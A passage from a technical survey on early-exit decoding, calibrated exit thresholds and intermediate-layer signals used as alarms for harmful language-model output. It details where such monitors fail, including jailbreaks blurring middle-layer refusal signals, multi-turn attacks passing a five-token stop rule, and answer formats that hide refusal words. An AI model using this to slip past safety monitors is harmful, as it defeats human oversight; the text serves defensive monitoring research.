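- The cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the layer, which is close to 1 when the layer has hardly changed the state's direction.
- The output of a small linear classifier, trained to predict whether the layer's top token is the one the full model would choose.

In the earlier three-word example, the middle layer gave "Sorry" 0.63 and "Sure" 0.23, a gap of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.3, the model would exit there and begin a refusal with "Sorry". With a threshold of 0.5, it would continue to the last layer, where "Sure" leads by 0.71, and write "Sure" instead.

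Schuster and colleagues tested the three scores on T5, a model with eight decoder layers, after training every layer to predict the next token. They set each threshold so that the text would differ from the full model's by at most 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average number of layers per token and the overall speed-up:

| Confidence score | Summarising news | Translation | Answering questions |
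|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| Hidden-state similarity | 8.00 layers, 1.00× | 7.68 layers, 1.00× | 2.00 layers, 1.68× |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 layers, 1.42× | 5.50 layers, 2.05× | 2.59 layers, 1.10× |

The probability gap uses the fewest layers, but computing it requires multiplying by the whole output matrix at every layer. On the summaries, this made the decoder perform about 2.3 times as many operations as the full model, though many of them could run in parallel. The classifier takes so little computation that it matched the gap's speed on two tasks despite using more layers.

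Other rules exit when the prediction stops changing much. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes two of these. One exits once several consecutive layers agree on the answer. The other applies to a model that reuses its layers, and exits once the KL divergence between successive steps falls below 0.0005. Agreement between layers can be misleading, though, because in models where the logit lens tends to return the token just read, a rule that waits for three layers to agree could exit on that token.

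### What early exits do to the rest of the text

When a model exits at layer 5, it has no hidden states for that token at layers 6 and above, yet later tokens may need to attend to them. CALM copies the layer-5 state to those layers. To test how this affects the output, Schuster and colleagues let the model exit at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's choice, which a real system could not know in advance. The model used an average of 1.53 of its eight layers, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, against 38.32 for the full model. When they instead copied the vectors that attention computes from the states, the score dropped to 23.02.

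The difference between 1.53 layers and the 5.73 in the table comes from not knowing the final answer in advance. Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, found the same problem in models without special training for early exits. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's final choice of token first became its top prediction at layer 21 to 23 of 32 on average, depending on the task. But the usual confidence rules were poor at finding that layer and gave only a slight speed-up. In long texts, errors from copied states also built up until the model repeated tokens and failed to stop.

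Mistakes near the start of a text do more damage because more tokens depend on them. CALM can therefore use a confidence threshold that falls as the response goes on. With a base threshold of 0.8 and the settings used for summaries, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends near 0.72. This suits summarisation, but it would make a monitor accept less confident predictions late in a response, where the harm may begin.

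According to *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026), early exit offers less benefit in newer models because they have fewer redundant layers than Llama 2, and further training after the first round tends to reduce this redundancy further. Larger models suit early exit better than smaller ones. The best exit layers depend mostly on the model and only weakly on the task, so an operator would have to measure them for each new model.

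An alarm can avoid some of these problems. If the full model keeps running while a detector reads layer 18, every token still gets all its hidden states, so none need to be copied. The detector can still be wrong about what the model will write, but its mistakes do not change the text.

### Setting the threshold with Learn-then-Test

A confidence of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right 90% of the time, so an operator has to choose a confidence threshold by measuring results on held-out examples. The simplest method is to choose the lowest threshold whose average loss on those examples is acceptable. The loss can be any measure between 0 and 1 of how much worse, or how different, the early output is. But a threshold may look acceptable only by chance, and this becomes more likely as the operator tries more thresholds.

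CALM uses a method called Learn-then-Test to allow for luck. For each threshold, it assumes that the true average loss exceeds the permitted level $\alpha$ and asks how surprising the measured loss $\hat L$ would then be. With $n$ examples and $\hat L$ below $\alpha$, one valid answer is

$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha-\hat L)^2}.$$

If $p$ is at most $\delta$, the permitted chance of failure, the threshold passes. The test begins with a high threshold, moves down in steps, and stops at the first failure. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 5%:

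| Threshold | Measured loss | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 0.017 | pass |
| 0.90 | 1.0% | 0.041 | pass |
| 0.85 | 1.5% | 0.086 | fail |
| 0.80 | – | – | not tested |

The operator uses a threshold of 0.90, although the measured loss at 0.85 was well below 5%. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one it tests, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Testing in a fixed order therefore keeps the total risk at or below 5%, however many thresholds are on the list. If the first threshold fails, the model never exits early and the loss is zero.

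The formula also determines how much data a guarantee requires. Even with zero measured loss, it takes 600 examples to bring $p$ down to 0.05. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter formula that needs fewer.

With 95% probability over the choice of held-out examples, the average loss on new inputs stays within the limit. This guarantee holds if the held-out and new inputs are drawn independently from the same source. It does not require the loss to fall steadily as the threshold rises, but stopping at the first failure gives good savings only if the loss falls roughly steadily.

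### Two alternatives with different guarantees

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, adapted two other methods to early exit. The first, conformal risk control, takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n\hat L + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. This amounts to adding one imaginary example with the worst possible result. With 100 examples, a limit of 5% and $B = 1$, the measured loss may be up to 4.05%. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker: the loss stays within the limit on average over many possible held-out samples. The operator has only one sample, and the threshold it produces may exceed the limit.

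The second method computes an upper confidence bound, a value that the true loss at a threshold exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. It starts at the highest threshold, moves down, and keeps the last threshold before the bound reaches the limit. As with Learn-then-Test, the result holds with probability $1-\delta$ for the sample actually drawn, but the method requires that the true average loss never increase as the threshold increases.

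As *CARE* (2026) states the theorem, conformal risk control originally requires that the loss never rise with the threshold on any single example. It also requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is slightly weaker than independence. Jazbec and colleagues replace the condition on single examples with one on the average loss, because a deeper layer often gets a case wrong that an earlier layer got right.

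That weaker condition isn't sufficient in general. For example, a model could have 20 exits, each wrong on 90% of inputs independently of the others, and a last layer that is always right. Confidence is fixed at each exit and rises with depth, so each threshold selects one exit, and the average loss never rises with the threshold. With one held-out example and a limit of 50%, the rule selects the earliest exit that is right on that example. Such an exit exists 88% of the time and is wrong on 90% of new inputs, so the average loss is 79%. This case is extreme, and the measured losses in the experiments by Jazbec and colleagues stayed within their limits. But an operator who needs a proof should use the confidence bound or Learn-then-Test.

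The savings were largest on images. With only 100 held-out images and a permitted accuracy loss of 5%, four image classifiers skipped an average of about 61% of their layers under conformal risk control and about 46% under the confidence bound at 90% probability. On CALM's summarisation and question-answering tasks, the confidence bound saved more computation than Learn-then-Test for the same guarantee.

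Part of that advantage comes from how the methods treat early exits that beat the full model. CALM's version counts them as zero loss, while the confidence bound lets them offset losses elsewhere. If an early exit is better than the full model by 0.2 on one input and worse by 0.2 on another, the average loss is 0.1 under CALM's version and zero under the confidence bound. Offsetting is reasonable when the goal is speed, but in a safety application it would mean that a better summary for one user makes up for a worse answer to another.

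The same methods can also stop a model before it finishes generating text. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) applies them to written reasoning, using one threshold to stop when the model is confident and a lower one to stop when it is unlikely to succeed. The two thresholds have to be set together because cases stopped by one never reach the other.

### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the held-out ones. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, argue that real inputs shift too often for a fixed threshold. Their system first trains a small network to estimate how reliable each layer's confidence is. During use, it tries different thresholds and gradually settles on those that best balance reliable confidence against the use of extra layers, without needing correct answers. Across tasks with text and images, it ran 1.70 to 2.10 times as fast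 as the full model and lost less than 2% in performance.

This only partly solves the problem for a safety alarm. The network that estimates reliability was trained on earlier data, so a new jailbreak may work against both it and the model. The system also learns by trying thresholds, including bad ones, on live traffic.

### Early layers are often confidently wrong

A confidence threshold works best when a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy at every layer. Researchers use the expected calibration error to measure how closely confidence matches accuracy. They group predictions by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 30 percentage points.

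Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found that the early layers of four Llama models were often highly confident in wrong answers on all eight of their classification tasks. An exit rule based on confidence would have returned those answers, so they allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward. They chose this cutoff by experiment and expect it to differ elsewhere.

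Here, "harmful context" means misleading material in a prompt, such as examples with wrong labels, not requests for dangerous content. The system compares its early answer with the answer the same model gives without that material. The loss is positive when the material made the answer worse and negative when it helped. If no layer is confident enough, the system ignores the material. Because the loss did not consistently rise or fall as the confidence threshold changed, the researchers used Learn-then-Test, after rescaling the loss so that negative values still counted.

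The average loss stayed within the limit in every test, but the system could still miss most misleading prompts. In one test, the model answered questions about passages that either contained the answer or were misleading, and the system ignored only 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the others. Wynn and colleagues also found that the average loss on misleading prompts alone could exceed the limit, even when the average over all prompts did not. For example, if 5% of prompts are attacks, every attack succeeds, and nothing goes wrong on the rest, the average loss is 5%, which satisfies a guarantee of at most 5%.

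Some neural networks are more overconfident in later layers than in early ones. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) found this pattern in image classifiers. In one with eight exits, overconfidence grew with depth even as accuracy rose from 65% to 75%.

A likely cause of this overconfidence in language models is that training prepares the output step only for the last layer. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) tested this in models that apply the same layers repeatedly, by finding the temperature that best corrected the predictions at each depth. The best temperature was about 1 at full depth, which means no correction was needed, and between 1.38 and 1.63 at every reduced depth. With two options, a temperature of 1.5 lowers a stated 90% to 81%. In models trained at varying depths, the best temperature stayed near 1 at every depth. Such training can therefore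 remove the overconfidence, but few deployed chat models have had it.

### Middle layers can be better calibrated than the last

Two other studies seem to show the opposite. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families in more than 100 languages, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In English, Llama 3 was best calibrated at the last layer, with a calibration error of 4.6%. In most other languages, its calibration was best at layer 24 of 32 or later, then got worse. On one test, using the best single layer instead of the last reduced the average error across languages from 22.4% to 14.3%.

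Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Across five open models, the probes were usually best calibrated around layers 16 to 24, and their calibration often worsened in the last layers. Calibration also depends on the probe's design. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested two kinds of probe on a 36-layer forecasting model. Both were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but only one was persistently overconfident.

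The studies conflict much less once it is clear what each confidence score refers to:

| Study | Confidence score | Event it should predict | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynn and colleagues | Probability of the layer's own top answer | That answer is correct | Often overconfident before layer 16 of 32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Probability the layer gives to the model's final answer | The final answer is correct | Best at the last layer in English, from layer 24 of 32 in most other languages |
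| Kale | Output of a trained probe | The final answer is correct | Best around layers 16 to 24 |

The same layer can do well on one measure of calibration and badly on another. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. Layer 10 gives B a probability of 90% and C 5%, and the model finally answers C. Wynn and colleagues score the layer on its own top answer, so layer 10 was 90% confident and wrong. *Beyond the Final Layer* scores the probability the layer gave to the model's final answer. Layer 10 gave that answer only 5%, and it was wrong, which counts as good calibration.

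The second measure is also unavailable when a system has to decide early. Zhou and colleagues look up the probability of the final answer in earlier layers, so the model has to finish before they know which probability to read. Their method can improve the confidence estimate for a finished answer, but a system cannot use it by itself to decide to stop at layer 24. The probes don't have this limitation, because they work directly on the hidden state.

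An exit rule or an alarm needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A layer with 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers are right, but its scores can't be used to tell which ones. This may explain some of the largest improvements Zhou and colleagues report. On maths problems in Bengali, which Llama 3 solved only 18% of the time, the calibration error fell from 66.0% at the last layer to 1.6% at layer 23, but a layer with about 18% confidence in every answer would do just as well. On the multiple-choice questions, moving to the best single layer raised Llama 3's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.64 to 0.71, but lowered that of Aya, a multilingual model, from 0.68 to 0.67.

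Kale's result about timing may be more useful for early warning. Kale found that probes work better after the model has answered than before, and so trained a second predictor to estimate the later probe's score from the hidden state before the answer. On factual questions, the calibration error was 0.161 for the ordinary early probe, 0.133 for the new predictor and 0.104 for the probe applied after the answer. The new predictor achieved about half the reduction in error that came from probing after the answer, before the model had generated any text. It transferred to other datasets of the same kind, but much less well between subjects such as factual recall and maths.

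### Agreement and quality are not harm

None of these methods measures harm. CALM can limit how much the early text differs from the full model's text, or how much worse it performs the task. If a 20-word instruction about a medicine loses the word "not", the ROUGE-L difference is only 0.026, far below the limit of 0.1 in the experiment above, even though the instruction now means the opposite. Two refusals with the same meaning can have a large ROUGE-L difference because most of their words differ. Task quality doesn't measure harm either, since a correct answer to a question about making a weapon is a high-quality answer.

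Early exit can also make a model less safe. Refusals in Llama-3.1-8B form so late that a version that exited at layer 18 to save time might answer questions that the full model refuses.

To use intermediate text in an alarm, an operator needs to know how often the alarm will be wrong about the finished response. Let $E$ be the intermediate text and $F$ the finished text. Write $H$ for whether a text is really harmful and $C$ for the verdict of a harm classifier. The alarm gives $C(E)$, and it is wrong when this differs from $H(F)$. If the two texts are equally harmful or harmless, and the classifier judges the intermediate one correctly, the alarm must be right. Every error therefore involves at least one of two failures, and

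$$P\big(C(E)\ne H(F)\big) \;\le\; P\big(H(E)\ne H(F)\big) + P\big(C(E)\ne H(E)\big).$$

The alarm's error rate is at most the rate at which the intermediate prediction and the final output differ in whether they are harmful, plus the classifier's own error rate. If these are 5% and 0.1%, the alarm is wrong at most 5.1% of the time. It is wrong at least 4.9% of the time, because the two errors can cancel out only when they occur together. A perfect classifier would lower the upper bound to 5.0%, while halving how often the two texts differ would lower it to 2.6%.

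The 5% has to refer to whole responses. If each token of a 100-token response had an independent 5% chance of being different, 99.4% of responses would differ in at least one token. Most of those differences would not affect how harmful the response is, but we couldn't tell from a per-token figure how many would.

The 0.1% is also easy to get wrong, because it has to be the classifier's error on intermediate text. Most classifiers are built for finished text, and Wynn and colleagues found that the text from very early layers was extremely poor. The bound can instead be written with the classifier's error on finished text:

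$$P\big(C(E)\ne H(F)\big) \;\le\; P\big(C(E)\ne C(F)\big) + P\big(C(F)\ne H(F)\big).$$

The first term is now how often the classifier's verdict changes between the two texts. An operator can measure this without human labels by running the classifier on both. Learn-then-Test can also use a change in verdict as its loss, which is 1 when the verdict changes and 0 when it doesn't. The exit threshold then limits changes in the harm verdict instead of changes in wording.

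An alarm can be useless even when its overall error rate is low. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and that the intermediate and finished texts differ in harmfulness for 60 of the harmful responses and 440 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The error rate is then 5% overall but 60% among the harmful responses.

Both bounds also hold for harmful responses alone if each rate on the right-hand side is measured only on those responses. Limiting misses to 5% with the simple Learn-then-Test formula would then take at least 600 harmful responses, even if the alarm caught every one. If one response in 100 is harmful, an operator would have to collect about 60,000 responses to find that many.

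## Warning signs in the decoded words

A lens turns a hidden state into probabilities for words, and those probabilities may contain signs of harmful output. Dangerous words may rank among the likely next tokens, the model may be unusually uncertain about what comes next, or words of agreement may outrank words of refusal. These signs need little or no labelled training data, which makes them useful for a new model. Their value as alarms depends on whether they track the request, the coming response or only the form of the prompt.

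### Harmful words behind a refusal

The most obvious sign is harmful text decoded from an intermediate layer. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, looked for it in Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers. They used 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to look less suspicious. For the first token of each response, they sent the hidden state from an intermediate layer straight to the output step, then let the model continue normally. The model answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of the requests without this shortcut and 40% with the best single layer, layer 25.

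Early decoding gave clearly more harmful text only when the researchers pooled the layers. They tried every second layer from 15 to 39 and counted a request as answered if any of the 13 attempts succeeded, which gave a success rate of 55%. This comparison favours early decoding, because the pooled rate is always at least as high as the rate for the best single layer. The result is also weak evidence about whether the model contains finished harmful answers, because only the first token came from the early layer and the complete model generated the rest. The experiment mainly shows how much a response can depend on its first token.

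In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) decoded the intermediate layers of small Qwen1.5 models while the models were refusing harmful requests. They took the 20 most likely tokens at each layer, at four points in each response. A judge model, which saw only the request and one word at a time, marked the words that named a harmful goal or a means of reaching it. In two examples, the 4-billion-parameter model refused the request while the decoded words included "credentials" and "phishing". After further training on 200 harmful examples, the model wrote these words in unsafe answers to the same prompts.

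*DANGERLENS* mainly compared models that had been trained on harmful examples before their safety training with models that had not. Both groups refused almost every harmful request, but the decoded lists from the first group contained more harmful words. The largest average difference was 0.106 words per list of 20, in the 4-billion-parameter model. This difference is useful for auditing how a model was trained, but an alarm for harmful responses that relied on these words would produce false alarms, because the models were refusing.

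A model almost certainly has to represent a request for a phishing email in order to refuse it, and the refusal itself may contain the word "phishing". Other methods also show this gap between what a model represents and what it writes. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) used probes to recover information that models had refused to give. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 recognised harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946, but changes to later layers could still change whether the model refused.

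Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and its model refuses 950 of them. If the lens shows a dangerous word in 80% of cases, whether or not the model refuses, the alarm fires 800 times. Only 40 of those alarms, or 5%, concern a harmful response, though the alarm may still be a good detector of harmful requests.

### A word that rises and then disappears

An experiment with ordinary words shows in more detail how a model can come close to writing something and then avoid it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, each with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. For example, one prompt asked for the capital of France without writing "Paris". Under greedy decoding, the model used the forbidden word on 624 prompts.

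Rana followed the word's probability through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, with the logit lens. It stayed near zero up to layer 21 in every condition. The table shows where it ended on the prompts for which the model strongly favoured the word, giving it a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction:

| | Final probability without the instruction | Final probability with the instruction |
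|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed (465 prompts) | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model used the word (438 prompts) | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25, then fell when the model obeyed and kept rising when it disobeyed. An alarm that fired on a rising probability at layer 25 would therefore stop answers in which the word never appears. Waiting until layer 27, the last layer, would avoid that mistake, but the alarm would then come no earlier than an ordinary check of the output.

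To find where the instruction takes effect, Rana copied hidden states from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state from any of layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, while copying it from layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed. Most of the suppression at this position therefore appears only in the last layers, so a lens applied to earlier layers is unlikely to detect it.

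Refusal words also appear late in this model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied the logit lens to 17 of its refusals and found that neither "sorry" nor the word that begins the refusal proper, such as "cannot", ranked first at layer 18 in any of them. In ten refusals examined word by word, "sorry" did not rank first until layer 22 or 23. Applying the lens at layer 18 would therefore be too early to detect either the forbidden word or the refusal.

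Rana's experiment also shows why a warning sign has to be tested on harmless cases. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. An alarm based on this pattern would therefore have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 93%. Comparing the word's probability with and without the instruction worked somewhat better. The instruction raised the probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

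The forbidden words were harmless and the answers were one word long, so the exact layers may differ for dangerous content. The same difficulty probably remains, because later layers can suppress a dangerous word just as they can suppress "Paris".

### Uncertainty across the prompt

A list of dangerous words misses any wording that nobody thought to include. Entropy avoids the list by measuring how uncertain the decoded prediction is, whatever the words are. At layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, it is

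$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_v p_{t,v}^{(\ell)} \ln p_{t,v}^{(\ell)},$$

where $p_{t,v}^{(\ell)}$ is the probability that the lens gives to token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it reaches its maximum of 11.8 when they are all equally likely. In the earlier example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "The", the entropy is 0.90 at the middle layer and 0.59 at the last, because the model has become more certain.

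Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, computed the entropy at every token of a prompt and asked whether it tended to rise or fall as the prompt went on. They measured this trend in three ways:

- Kendall's $\tau$ compares every pair of positions. It is the number of pairs in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the number of pairs.
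- Spearman's $\rho$ replaces the entropies with their ranks and correlates these with position.
- Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

Suppose the entropies at five successive tokens are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. Entropy falls in nine of the ten pairs of tokens and rises in one, so $\tau$ is $(1-9)/10 = -0.8$. Spearman's $\rho$ is −0.9. If the typical direction is downward, monotonicity is 0.75, because three of the four steps go down.

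The direction was downward for Llama and Qwen and upward for Gemma. The researchers estimated it for each model on held-out data, so the method needs a few labelled prompts even though it trains no classifier. They read eight layers in each model and reported their main results at about 69% of its depth:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers read | 0, 4, 8, 13, 17, 22, 26, 31 | 0, 5, 9, 14, 18, 25, 30, 35 | 0, 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 24, 27 |
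| Layer for the main results | 22 | 25 | 19 |
| Mean AUROC, monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Mean AUROC, Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean AUROC, monotonicity, on hard negatives | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

The AUROCs in the first two rows are averages over six comparisons, which pair each of three collections of harmful requests with each of two collections of harmless prompts. The last row uses hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests in subject and wording, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

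On hard negatives, the signal does worse than guessing. In Llama, with harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, the AUROC was 0.090, so the harmless prompt received the higher danger score in 91% of pairs. Reversing the score would fix this comparison but make it wrong on comparisons with ordinary prompts, where the original direction works.

Some of the prompts labelled harmless are debatable, such as one asking for an email that prompts a user for login credentials. But random labelling errors would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 and could not push it so far below. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful. They add that the poor result does not imply more false alarms in ordinary use, where most harmless prompts are routine. That may be true, but they report no false-alarm rate at any threshold, and false alarms would be most likely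 to affect people with legitimate questions about medicine, crime or security.

### What else the entropy trend might measure

Prompt length may explain much of the result. A model has little context at the start of a text, so its uncertainty will often fall over the first few tokens and then level off. That initial fall could dominate the trend in a one-sentence request, whereas hundreds of later tokens would dilute it in a long chat prompt. Benchmark requests for harmful content are often one sentence long, and so are the hard negatives that the paper quotes. This would explain why the method separates harmful requests from ordinary chat prompts but not from hard negatives, although it would not explain the upward trend in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues name prompt length as one influence on entropy and leave a comparison with a length-only baseline to future work.

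Another of their results points to simple features of the text. In Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.930 at layer 0, before the model had done much to combine the meanings of different tokens. A maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens, and a single unusual token can determine it.

The case for middle layers is weaker than the paper's main conclusion suggests. In Qwen, the AUROC for monotonicity was 0.941 at layer 25, almost the same as the 0.929 at the last layer. In Llama, it had already reached 0.931 at layer 4. Average entropy, which ignores the trend, gave an AUROC of 0.912 for Llama and 0.919 for Qwen at the last layer. Only Gemma had a clear peak in the middle layers, with the AUROC for monotonicity falling from 0.759 at layer 19 to 0.567 at the last layer.

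The method also classifies prompts, not responses. This helps with early warning because the score is available before the model writes anything, but the score can't be used to predict whether the model will refuse a request or answer it. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any of the harmful prompts led to a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma versions they used had not been trained as assistants, so the signal doesn't depend on a model having learned to refuse.

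Two details are worth checking when reproducing the result. First, the paper's formula applies the output matrix without the final normalisation. If the program does the same, a longer hidden-state vector gives larger logits and hence lower entropy, so the trend may partly reflect vector length. Second, an appendix describes monotonicity differently, as upward change relative to total change, which would give large steps more weight than small ones. Computing entropy requires logits for the whole vocabulary, so by the earlier count, reading one layer of Llama adds about 7% to the computation needed to process the prompt.

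### Words of agreement and refusal

The emotional tone of the decoded words might be a better warning sign than the topic or the uncertainty. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, decoded Llama-2-7B-chat's hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer. Between layers 16 and 24, harmless requests produced positive words such as "glad" and "good", and harmful requests produced negative ones such as "sorry" and "unsafe". Later layers turned these into the usual opening words of an answer or a refusal. The version of the model without safety training did not show this pattern.

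Jailbreaks made the words decoded from the middle layers ambiguous, which is a serious weakness in a warning sign. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* measured the pattern's strength by how consistently the same five words appeared across harmful requests. Across seven chat models, jailbreaks succeeded less often where consistency was higher (a correlation of −0.81). Consistency was 0.81 in Llama-2-13B-chat, where about 1% of jailbreaks succeeded, and 0.25 in Vicuna-7B, where 65% did. Seven models is a small sample, and comparing whole models doesn't show how well the words would separate a successful attack from a failed one on the same model.

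Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested a similar idea on individual responses. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, reads only the last layer, so it also tests whether an alarm based on such words needs intermediate layers at all. At each step $t$ of the response, it computes a margin

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t),$$

where the two terms are average logits for words of compliance and words of refusal. The compliance list has 21 phrases, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1". The refusal list has 26, such as "I can't", "Sorry" and "illegal". The method splits the phrases into tokens and averages the ten highest logits from each list. If the averages are 12 and 14.5, the margin is −2.5 and refusal leads. The matching is crude, since the "1" in "Step 1" counts as a sign of compliance wherever it appears.

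The test covered four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three types of attack: a conversation that builds up context over several turns, an automatically optimised string added to the request, and a fictional story template. Sixty harmful requests for each combination of model and attack produced 720 responses, and a safety classifier judged 285 of them harmful. These labels are imperfect, as the classifier agreed with 102 of 132 clear human verdicts in a check that deliberately included many disputed cases.

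The average margin over the first five tokens predicted which responses would be harmful with an AUROC of 0.771. The position where the margin first turned negative gave 0.784. A trained classifier that combined 13 features of the margin reached 0.826, but some of its features, such as the average over the whole response, are not yet available after five tokens. A simple baseline that looks for refusal keywords did nearly as well, at 0.748.

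These figures are inflated because they pool all 12 combinations of model and attack. A score can do well on the pooled data partly by separating combinations in which the attack usually succeeds from those in which it usually fails. Within single combinations, the AUROC for the first five tokens ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 and averaged 0.72.

### Whether the middle layers add anything

Park and colleagues also compared the margin with predictions from hidden states. One of these used a direction in a middle layer that points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and scored each response by how far its hidden states lay along it. The other was a classifier trained on hidden states and known outcomes. The AUROCs below use the first five tokens of each response:

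| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at the last layer | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Direction in a middle layer | 0.861 | 0.588 | 0.770 | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Trained classifier on hidden states | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.803 |

For Llama, the margin did as well as either alternative, so reading a middle layer did not improve prediction. For Mistral and Gemma, the middle-layer direction was clearly better than the margin. For Qwen, the margin and the direction were both close to guessing, and only the trained classifier gave a useful prediction. The improvement in Qwen therefore seems to have come from training on examples, not from reading a middle layer alone.

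A better word list might help too, but it may not work on new attacks. Park and colleagues built lists of the words most typical of responses to successful and failed attacks. On finished responses, these lists gave AUROCs of about 0.9 for the type of attack they came from and about 0.65 for the others. The most useful words were specific to the harmful subjects that each attack happened to elicit. General words such as "Sure" and "Sorry" are less informative but depend less on the subject.

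The method needs logits for every word on both lists. Some commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens, and in a simulation with Llama this limit left 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens visible. The company that runs the model has all the logits, but an outside auditor may not.

### A rule that stops the response after five tokens

Park and colleagues turned the margin into an alarm with a simple rule. If refusal words have not taken the lead at any of the first five tokens, the system stops the response and substitutes a standard refusal. At 50 tokens a second, this needs a buffer of only a tenth of a second. The rule reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%, but its effect depended heavily on the attack:

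| Type of attack | Harmful responses without the rule | Harmful responses with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation over several turns | 41 of 240 | 41 of 240 |
| Optimised string | 105 of 240 | 45 of 240 |
| Story template | 139 of 240 | 8 of 240 |
| All | 285 of 720 | 94 of 720 |

Overall, the rule stopped 191 of 285 harmful responses, a detection rate of 67%. It stopped no successful attacks in the four multi-turn tests, one for each model. Of the 45 attacks with an optimised string that still succeeded, 32 were against Mistral.

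The false-alarm rate depends just as much on the format. The rule never fired on plain harmless requests, but when Park and colleagues put harmless requests into the same formats as the attacks, it stopped 46.0% of the responses.

It is surprising that the rule stopped no answers to plain requests, because one would expect refusal words to stay behind in a helpful answer, which would trigger the rule. If the rule worked as described, the margin must have turned negative within the first five tokens of all of those answers. It must also have done so early in all 41 harmful responses from the multi-turn attacks, since the rule let them through. A negative margin therefore does not reliably indicate a refusal. Park and colleagues observe that on harmless prompts the sign of the margin mostly reflects the prompt's format. Much of what the rule detects may be the unusual format of the optimised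 strings and story templates.

They also tried a stricter version, which stops a response only if the margin was below 6.3 before the first token as well:

| | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that remain | 13.1% | 22.5% |
| Share of harmful responses stopped | 67% | 43% |
| False alarms on harmless requests in attack format | 46.0% | 12.6% |

The false alarm rate fell to zero for Gemma and Qwen and to 6.1% for Llama, but it hardly changed for Mistral, going from 45.6% to 44.4%. Mistral's margins on these harmless prompts averaged between 3.1 and 5.3 before the first token, below the limit of 6.3, so the extra condition rarely changed the result. An operator would need a separate limit for each model, set on held-out prompts.

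An alarm that detects refusal words depends on the answer format too. Telling the model to reply with only a letter suppresses those words, so the alarm would miss even dangerous questions. Epifantsev and colleagues also found that Llama chose the correct letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused.

### Opening words in reasoning models

Opening words are even less informative in reasoning models. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two such models, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. In reasoning models, these words seem to mark the start of reasoning rather than acceptance of the request.

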